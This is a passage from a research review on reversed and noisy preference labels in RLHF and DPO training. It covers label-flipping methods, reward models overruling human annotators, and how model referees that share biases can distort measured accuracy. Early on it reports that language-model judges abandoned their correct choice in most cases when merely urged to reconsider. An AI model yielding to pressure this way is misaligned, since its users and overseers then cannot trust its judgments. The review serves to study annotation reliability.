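The explanations suggest that some participants weren't fully deceived. The explanation matched the participant's original choice in 34.5 percent of the swaps and the substitute in 21 percent. Participants noticed another 9 percent of the swaps, and the remaining explanations were too vague to classify. Some participants may have written from memory without reading the page closely. The page also showed only one response, which made the swap harder to spot.

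The experiment suggests that asking annotators to confirm or explain a recorded choice is a weak check for reversed labels. It doesn't mean that 91 percent of preference labels are wrong, because the participants' first choices were unaffected.

Language models that act as judges made a different mistake. Wu told 15 of them that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent. But when Wu correctly stated their choice and urged them to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91 percent of the time.

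### Finding the planted errors

Even someone who knew the true probability of every preference couldn't find all the reversed labels. People sometimes choose the response that most others reject, and such a choice looks exactly like a reversed label. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, the lowest possible error rate in telling which is:

1 / (1 + e^|margin|)

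For a margin of 1.5 this is 18 percent, and for a margin of 3.5 it is 3 percent.

The training method flags a label when the model's margin contradicts it by more than a set amount, so each flag is a preference flip larger than that amount. The method was tested in a simulation where only pairs with true margins of at least 3.5 had reversed labels, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with 10 to 30 percent of 19,852 UltraFeedback labels reversed at random.

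| | Simulation | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels flagged | 95% | 30–31% |
| Untouched labels flagged | 0.8% | 11–13% |
| Flags that were planted reversals | 91% | 24–50% |

In the realistic case, the method missed more than two-thirds of the reversed labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged had not been reversed. Even so, a separate reward model preferred the trained assistant's responses about 54 percent of the time over those of an assistant trained on the original labels with ordinary DPO.

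According to Luo and colleagues, a rival method, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), did equally well without locating the errors. It uses the margin to divide each pair's training signal among keeping the label, reversing it and treating the pair as a tie. Luo and colleagues found that the reversing part fell on planted errors no more often than chance. Cho and colleagues report better detection. With 20 percent of labels reversed, a planted error had a 73 percent chance of getting a higher reversal score than another pair. Both methods beat ordinary DPO even when no labels were reversed, so training a good assistant is weak evidence that a method has found the wrong labels.

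Cho and colleagues caution that the untouched labels contain natural errors. Wu estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the labels in Anthropic's data are wrong, based on the 63 percent agreement between researchers and crowd workers, though the equal-noise formula would give about 24 percent. Suppose 150 of 1,000 original labels are wrong and researchers reverse 300 at random. On average, 45 of the reversals correct a wrong label, and 105 wrong labels stay untouched. A perfect student would flip those 105 labels and the 255 correct labels that the researchers reversed. Every flip would be right, but the researchers would record that the student flipped 85 percent of the reversed labels with a flip precision of 71 percent.

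### Reversals that depend on the pair

Since annotators find some pairs harder than others, Xu and colleagues estimate a separate reversal probability ε for each pair. They predict it with logistic regression from the lengths of the two responses, how well the language model predicts the text, and the model's implicit rewards, including the margin between them. Training alternates between updating this estimator and updating the assistant. The loss is the negative logarithm of the formula given earlier, where p is now the model's probability for the recorded choice.

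Suppose the estimator gives a pair an ε of 0.3, and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.2. The recorded label then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.38. Of this, 0.24 comes from the case where the label was reversed, so the chance of a reversal is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63 percent.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues scored each label with a randomly initialized model of the same logistic form and reversed every label whose score passed a threshold. They gave the estimator only the length features, so that it wouldn't match the reversal rule exactly. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test pairs for a one-billion-parameter model. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's data with a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

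| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| UltraFeedback, estimated reversals | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| HH_Golden, ordinary DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| HH_Golden, estimated reversals | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

The method kept most of its accuracy even with 40 percent of the labels reversed. The quality of the responses improved less. With 40 percent reversed on UltraFeedback, the win rate against the untuned model rose from 64 to 70 percent.

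The planted errors suited the method because they followed a logistic rule, the same kind of rule the method uses to model errors. With real labels, the preference probability p and the error rate ε are hard to separate. If annotators choose the longer response in 62 percent of similar pairs, they may prefer it 62 percent of the time with no labels reversed, or 80 percent of the time with 30 percent of their labels reversed. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimates of ε converge to the right values, but the proof assumes that the model's preferences are already accurate.

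Trusted labels can help separate the two. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a bias toward long responses by reversing 6.56 percent of the training labels. They used influence functions, which estimate how each training pair affects a model's errors on a chosen set of validation pairs. Reversing the labels that appeared most harmful raised accuracy by up to 14 percent on validation pairs where the concise response was better, and slightly lowered it where the longer one was better. The researchers suspect that part of the gain came from removing bias already present in Anthropic's labels. Their method needs validation pairs that expose a particular bias, so someone has to suspect the bias first.

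## Models that overrule recorded human preferences

Reward models also contradict human labels in ordinary datasets, where nobody has deliberately added errors. The human choice is then the weak label, and researchers need another source for the gold label. They have mostly used a second model, because it can label thousands of pairs cheaply. Whether a flip counts as a correction therefore depends on the second model's label.

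### Ten reward models on Anthropic's data

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Each model was trained on the same pairs in a different random order. For each pair, the researchers averaged the ten models' score margins in favor of the human choice and called the result preference strength. A negative value means that the models, on average, scored the response the annotator rejected higher.

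About 25 percent of the training pairs had a negative average margin, although every model had trained on those labels. In one pair, the user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator chose "That's a tough one." over a paragraph of study advice, and the average margin was −5.86. In another pair, both responses ask what kind of running the user has in mind, and the average margin was 0.0027.

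The 25 percent is close to the 24 percent error rate that the equal-noise formula gives for Anthropic's data, but this doesn't mean that the models found the mistaken labels, because differences in taste also produce negative margins. If 30 percent of people would rather get a clarifying question than an immediate answer, a reward model that learns the majority's taste will contradict all of the minority's labels.

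As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the held-out validation pairs. They sorted the pairs by average margin and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4 percent of the group with the lowest margins, 54.4 percent of the pairs with margins near zero, and 95.6 percent of the group with the highest margins.

Assuming GPT-4 always picked a winner, it agreed with the reward models on 83.6 percent of the 500 pairs in the lowest group. That is the flip precision for this group if GPT-4's labels are treated as correct, but the group makes up only about 3 percent of the validation set. For pairs near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the human label slightly more than half the time, so only about half of the flips there are right. The precision over all flips probably lies between these figures, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

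### Flipping or removing suspect labels

Wang and colleagues then divided the training pairs into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Flipping the labels in the lowest 20 percent and retraining improved validation accuracy. They took this to confirm that many of the original labels were wrong.

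The improvement follows almost automatically from the below-chance result. In a Bradley–Terry model, reversing every training label has the same effect as reversing the sign of every score. If the original labels produce a model with 40 percent accuracy, the reversed labels should produce one with about 60 percent. The below-chance result is only weak evidence that the original labels are wrong. The researchers selected these pairs because they conflict with patterns in the other labels, and the validation labels follow the same patterns, so a set of sincere minority opinions would also give below-chance accuracy.

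Training on the full dataset is a better test, and there the result depended on which labels were used to measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that flip or soften suspect labels, measuring accuracy on the original human validation labels, on GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two agree. Models trained without label correction did best on the original human labels, while models trained with it did better overall across the three sets.

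The uncorrected models must have learned something regular about the annotators' choices. The researchers say these models were overfitting to noise, but learning random errors in the training labels wouldn't raise accuracy on held-out labels, because nobody can predict the random errors there. The models may have learned a shared mistake, such as trusting web addresses that don't work, or a real preference that GPT-4's labels don't reflect.

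Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested whether flipping suspect labels works better than removing the pairs. They trained eight-billion-parameter assistants with DPO on four datasets and scored the responses with a "gold" reward model. One of their methods, following Wang and colleagues, uses the average margins of reward models trained on the same data. Another takes a majority vote of six public reward models.

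| Training labels | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Low margins removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Low margins flipped | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority-vote suspects removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority-vote suspects flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs beat flipping them in seven of the eight comparisons, and flipping clearly beat the original labels in only one. For the margin method, Yeh and Li tried cleaning 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the data and reported the best result, so the flipped scores are already favorable. Removing a correct label only loses some data, while flipping it adds an error. This would explain the pattern if many of the suspect labels were correct. But the scores come from another reward model, so they don't show which labels were wrong.

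The number of suspect labels also depends on the detector. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that searches datasets for label errors. It flagged 39 percent of HH-RLHF and 48 percent of SHP, another set of human preferences, but under 4 percent of HelpSteer, in which people rated responses individually. Pan and colleagues treated each response as a separate example, so some of the flags in HH-RLHF probably mark chosen responses that are poor but better than the rejected ones.

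### A small model against human annotators

Even a weak model can contradict human labels. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on some of the HH-RLHF pairs and had it label the rest. Its labels matched the human ones 60.6 percent of the time. They then trained larger assistants on the small model's labels and compared them with assistants trained on the human labels for the same pairs.

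When the small model and the annotators disagreed, a public reward model with seven billion parameters scored the small model's choice higher in 44.3 percent of cases. The human choice scored at least as well in the other 55.7 percent, though Tao and Li emphasize that the small model's share is nearly half. In 1,000 pairs, the small model contradicts 394 human labels. If the reward model's scores are treated as correct and exact ties are ignored, 175 of these flips are corrections and 219 are harmful, so replacing the human labels with the small model's would lower their accuracy by 4.4 points. GPT-4 similarly preferred the small model's choice in 46 percent of mismatches.

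One of the mismatches shows why a person might trust the small model over the annotator. The user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The annotator preferred "Most health benefits, or more specifically, most nutrients?", which the reward model scored 3.25. The small model chose a response that suggests kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, which scored 6.82. The clarifying question might suit some users, but the second response at least answers what the user asked.

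Most mismatches were closer than this. The response that both preferred scored an average of 2.27 points higher on matched pairs, while the human choice scored only 0.36 higher on mismatches. Tao and Li also sampled 100 pairs from each group and asked GPT-4 to choose between the responses in each pair ten times. On average, the more frequent choice received 84% of the answers on matches and 66% on mismatches.

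In ten coin tosses, the more common side makes up 0.62 of the results on average. GPT-4's choices on the mismatches were therefore only slightly more consistent than chance. Many of these pairs may be effectively tied, and if so, labeling a flip as a correction or as harmful means little.

The small model's errors did less damage in training than random ones. An assistant trained on its labels got an average score of 4.84 from the reward model, compared with 3.91 for one trained on human labels that Tao and Li reversed at random to the same 60.6 percent match rate. Both this result and Wu's seemingly conflicting finding that reversing labels on close pairs did more damage than reversing them on easy ones may hold, because Wu measured how reward models ranked pairs, while Tao and Li measured the quality of an assistant's writing.

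### Accuracy or a reward model's score

Burns and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out human preferences and found that weakly supervised reward models fell well short of the ceiling. Tao and Li object that human preferences are noisy and unreliable, which makes accuracy on them "a questionable metric". They prefer to measure the reward model's score for the assistant's responses, and by that measure the small model's labels worked at least as well as human labels. A 1.3-billion-parameter assistant scored 4.84 with the small model's labels and 4.63 with human labels, and a larger assistant based on Mistral scored 7.90 and 7.19.

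Uniform random label noise is a weak reason to reject accuracy as a metric, since it doesn't change which of two models scores higher. The case against accuracy is stronger when annotators make the same mistakes or when many pairs have no right answer.

Scoring with a reward model doesn't avoid these problems, because the reward model also learned from preference labels. The results also depended on the evaluator. GPT-4 compared the assistants' responses to 100 prompts and rated the two kinds of training about equal, even for the Mistral assistant. The 125-million-parameter model was also a better labeler than GPT-4 according to the reward model's scores, although Tao and Li use GPT-4 elsewhere to judge quality.

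The advantage over human labels is also uncertain for the smaller assistant. Across five random splits of the data, the average score was 4.81, compared with 4.67 for human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. This difference could easily come from random variation between runs. Two other reward models also favored the small model's labels, which makes it less likely that the main result depends on one reward model's quirks, though they may share biases with it.

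The two measures also differ in that accuracy shows how well a model judges pairs, while the reward score shows how well an assistant writes after training. An assistant can learn to write well from labels that are wrong mainly on near-ties, so Tao and Li's results don't contradict those of Burns and colleagues.

### Flipped labels as ground truth

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, went further and used labels flipped by a reward model as the gold standard. Their method aims to reduce human labeling. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. People then label a small number of pairs that the reward model's margins suggest GPT-4o got wrong, and the cycle repeats. The researchers simulated the people with existing human labels from HH-RLHF and from TL;DR, OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries.

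Before the experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on all of those human labels and reversed every label to which the model assigned a negative margin. This changed 25 percent of the HH-RLHF labels (roughly 40,000 pairs) and 20 percent of the TL;DR labels (roughly 19,000 pairs). They explain that human errors would otherwise be mixed with the difficult pairs their method is meant to find, which would unfairly penalize the method.

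To check the flips, the researchers trained three-billion-parameter assistants with DPO on both versions of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each assistant's responses with those of the same model before preference training.

| | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| TL;DR | 59.4% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. With about 4,000 test prompts, the 4.7-point gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, but the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR could be due to chance. Neither result measures how many labels are correct. Flipping also makes the labels more consistent with one another, and that consistency could make them easier to learn from even if many of the reversed labels were sincere minority choices.

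The altered labels also affect the main results. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7 percent with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6 percent after people had supposedly labeled 6 percent of the pairs. Labeling the full dataset with the resulting model and training again raised accuracy to 91.8 percent. But a reward model had reversed the recorded human choice in a quarter of the gold labels. The paper describes only one kind of reward model, based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so the model that altered the gold labels was apparently the same kind as the model being tested.

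High agreement with such labels may mean only that two similar models judge alike. If a quarter of the test labels were flipped, a model that matches 91.8 percent of them could match between 66.8 and 83.2 percent of the original human choices. The comparison that Xu and colleagues call fully human-annotated also uses the flipped labels, so their method's advantage over it does not show an advantage over the original human choices.

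### When the referee shares the strong model's biases

A referee that makes the same mistakes as the strong model will count harmful flips as corrections. Let P be the true flip precision. Let a be the probability that the referee supports a flip that is right, and s the probability that it supports a flip that is wrong. Then:

measured precision = P × a + (1 − P) × s

If the referee is right with probability a on every pair, regardless of what the strong model does, s is 1 − a. Shared biases make s larger. Wang and colleagues' lowest group had a measured precision of 83.6 percent with GPT-4 as referee. If a is 0.9, the true precision depends on s as follows:

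| Chance that the referee supports a wrong flip (s) | True flip precision |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (unrelated errors) | 92% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 36% |

The same measured result could therefore come from flips that are almost all correct or from flips that are mostly wrong. Determining s requires knowing which flips are wrong, and the referee's labels alone don't show that.

A bias toward long answers is one way this could happen. A reward model that learned this bias from Anthropic's annotators could reverse their labels where they chose the shorter answer, and a language model with the same bias would confirm those flips. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore length when it compared assistants, and Xu and colleagues asked Claude to favor concise responses, but such instructions may not remove the bias completely.

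In the pairs about studying and vegetables, the models preferred the longer response, which also seems more useful, so these examples don't show whether length or usefulness led to the flips, either. Researchers could get better evidence by reporting flips toward longer and shorter responses separately, and by checking flip precision on pairs of similar length.

Referees can also be wrong about a whole class of pairs. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on responses that should rely on supplied documents. In one group of pairs, the documents didn't contain the answer, so the correct choice was the response that declined to answer. Skywork-Reward, a specialized reward model, chose it only 2 percent of the time. If that model were the referee, a student's corrections to labels in this group would look like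 harmful flips.

### Relabeling with several model judges

Franzone and colleagues also tested whether their own gold labels depended on the judge. They started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four models answered the questions from retrieved passages, some of which lacked the necessary information. A fifth model judged whether each response attempted an answer and, if so, whether the answer was faithful to the passages, correct and complete. A fixed rule turned these judgments into 1,220 preference pairs.

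Three other models then rejudged all 2,400 responses. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the new judgments, 1,119 of the 1,220 pairs (91.7 percent) kept the same preferred response and 15 (1.2 percent) reversed. The other 86 presumably became ties. Someone using these gold labels to count flips could drop the pairs that changed or report flips on them separately.

The overall figure makes the labels look more reliable than many of them are. In 957 of the pairs, the preference depended only on whether a response attempted an answer or declined, which is easy to see. The judges preserved 99.8 percent of those, or about 955. In the other 263 pairs, the preference depended on faithfulness, correctness or completeness, and the judges preserved only about 164, or 62 percent. Ordinary preference labels require judgments closer to these harder ones.

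Agreement among the judges was lowest on faithfulness. They gave the same judgment 84.3 percent of the time, but most responses were faithful, so chance alone would have produced 74.7 percent agreement. Kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.77 for correctness.

Relabeling of this kind can identify unstable labels but not mistakes that all the judges share. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among models doesn't replace validation by legal experts. Their judges assessed correctness against reference answers, so the labels rest partly on legal knowledge from outside the judges, which is an advantage over asking a model which response it prefers.

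### Finding an independent referee

An independent referee should make mistakes unrelated to the strong model's. A reward model trained on the disputed labels is a poor choice, because it may have learned the same biases from them. A model from another company may be better, but companies train their models on similar text and sometimes on the output of one another's models.

Researchers could have several people relabel the disputed pairs without seeing the original label or the strong model's choice. Both should be hidden because most participants in Wu's experiment didn't object when a page listed the wrong choice as theirs. Researchers should also mix in pairs on which the model and the original annotator agree, so that the people relabeling them don't know which pairs are disputed.

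Researchers can estimate flip precision to within about seven percentage points by relabeling a random sample of 200 flips rather than a whole dataset, apart from errors in the new labels. The sample should be drawn from all flips, since precision among the most confident ones can be much higher than average. If five people label each pair, researchers could also identify pairs that divide opinion and count them separately.

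New annotators can still share the old ones' weaknesses, so technical questions need experts with time to check the answers.

Automatic checks, such as running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution, are the most independent way to settle disagreements between models and human labels. Their results don't depend on anyone's taste in writing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that an ensemble of model judges scored 89.6 percent on pairs that test correctness and 75.7 percent on pairs that record human preferences. The lower score could reflect worse judgment by the models or noisier human labels. Researchers can rule out noisier human labels on pairs with checkable answers.

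Some disputed human preferences also involve a checkable claim. In one of Tao and Li's mismatches, a user who plans to go snorkeling asks whether life jackets prevent people from going underwater. The small model preferred a response saying that a life jacket is "not supposed to prevent you from going underwater". GPT-4 showed no clear preference between the two responses across ten trials, but trying to dive in a life jacket would show that the claim is misleading.
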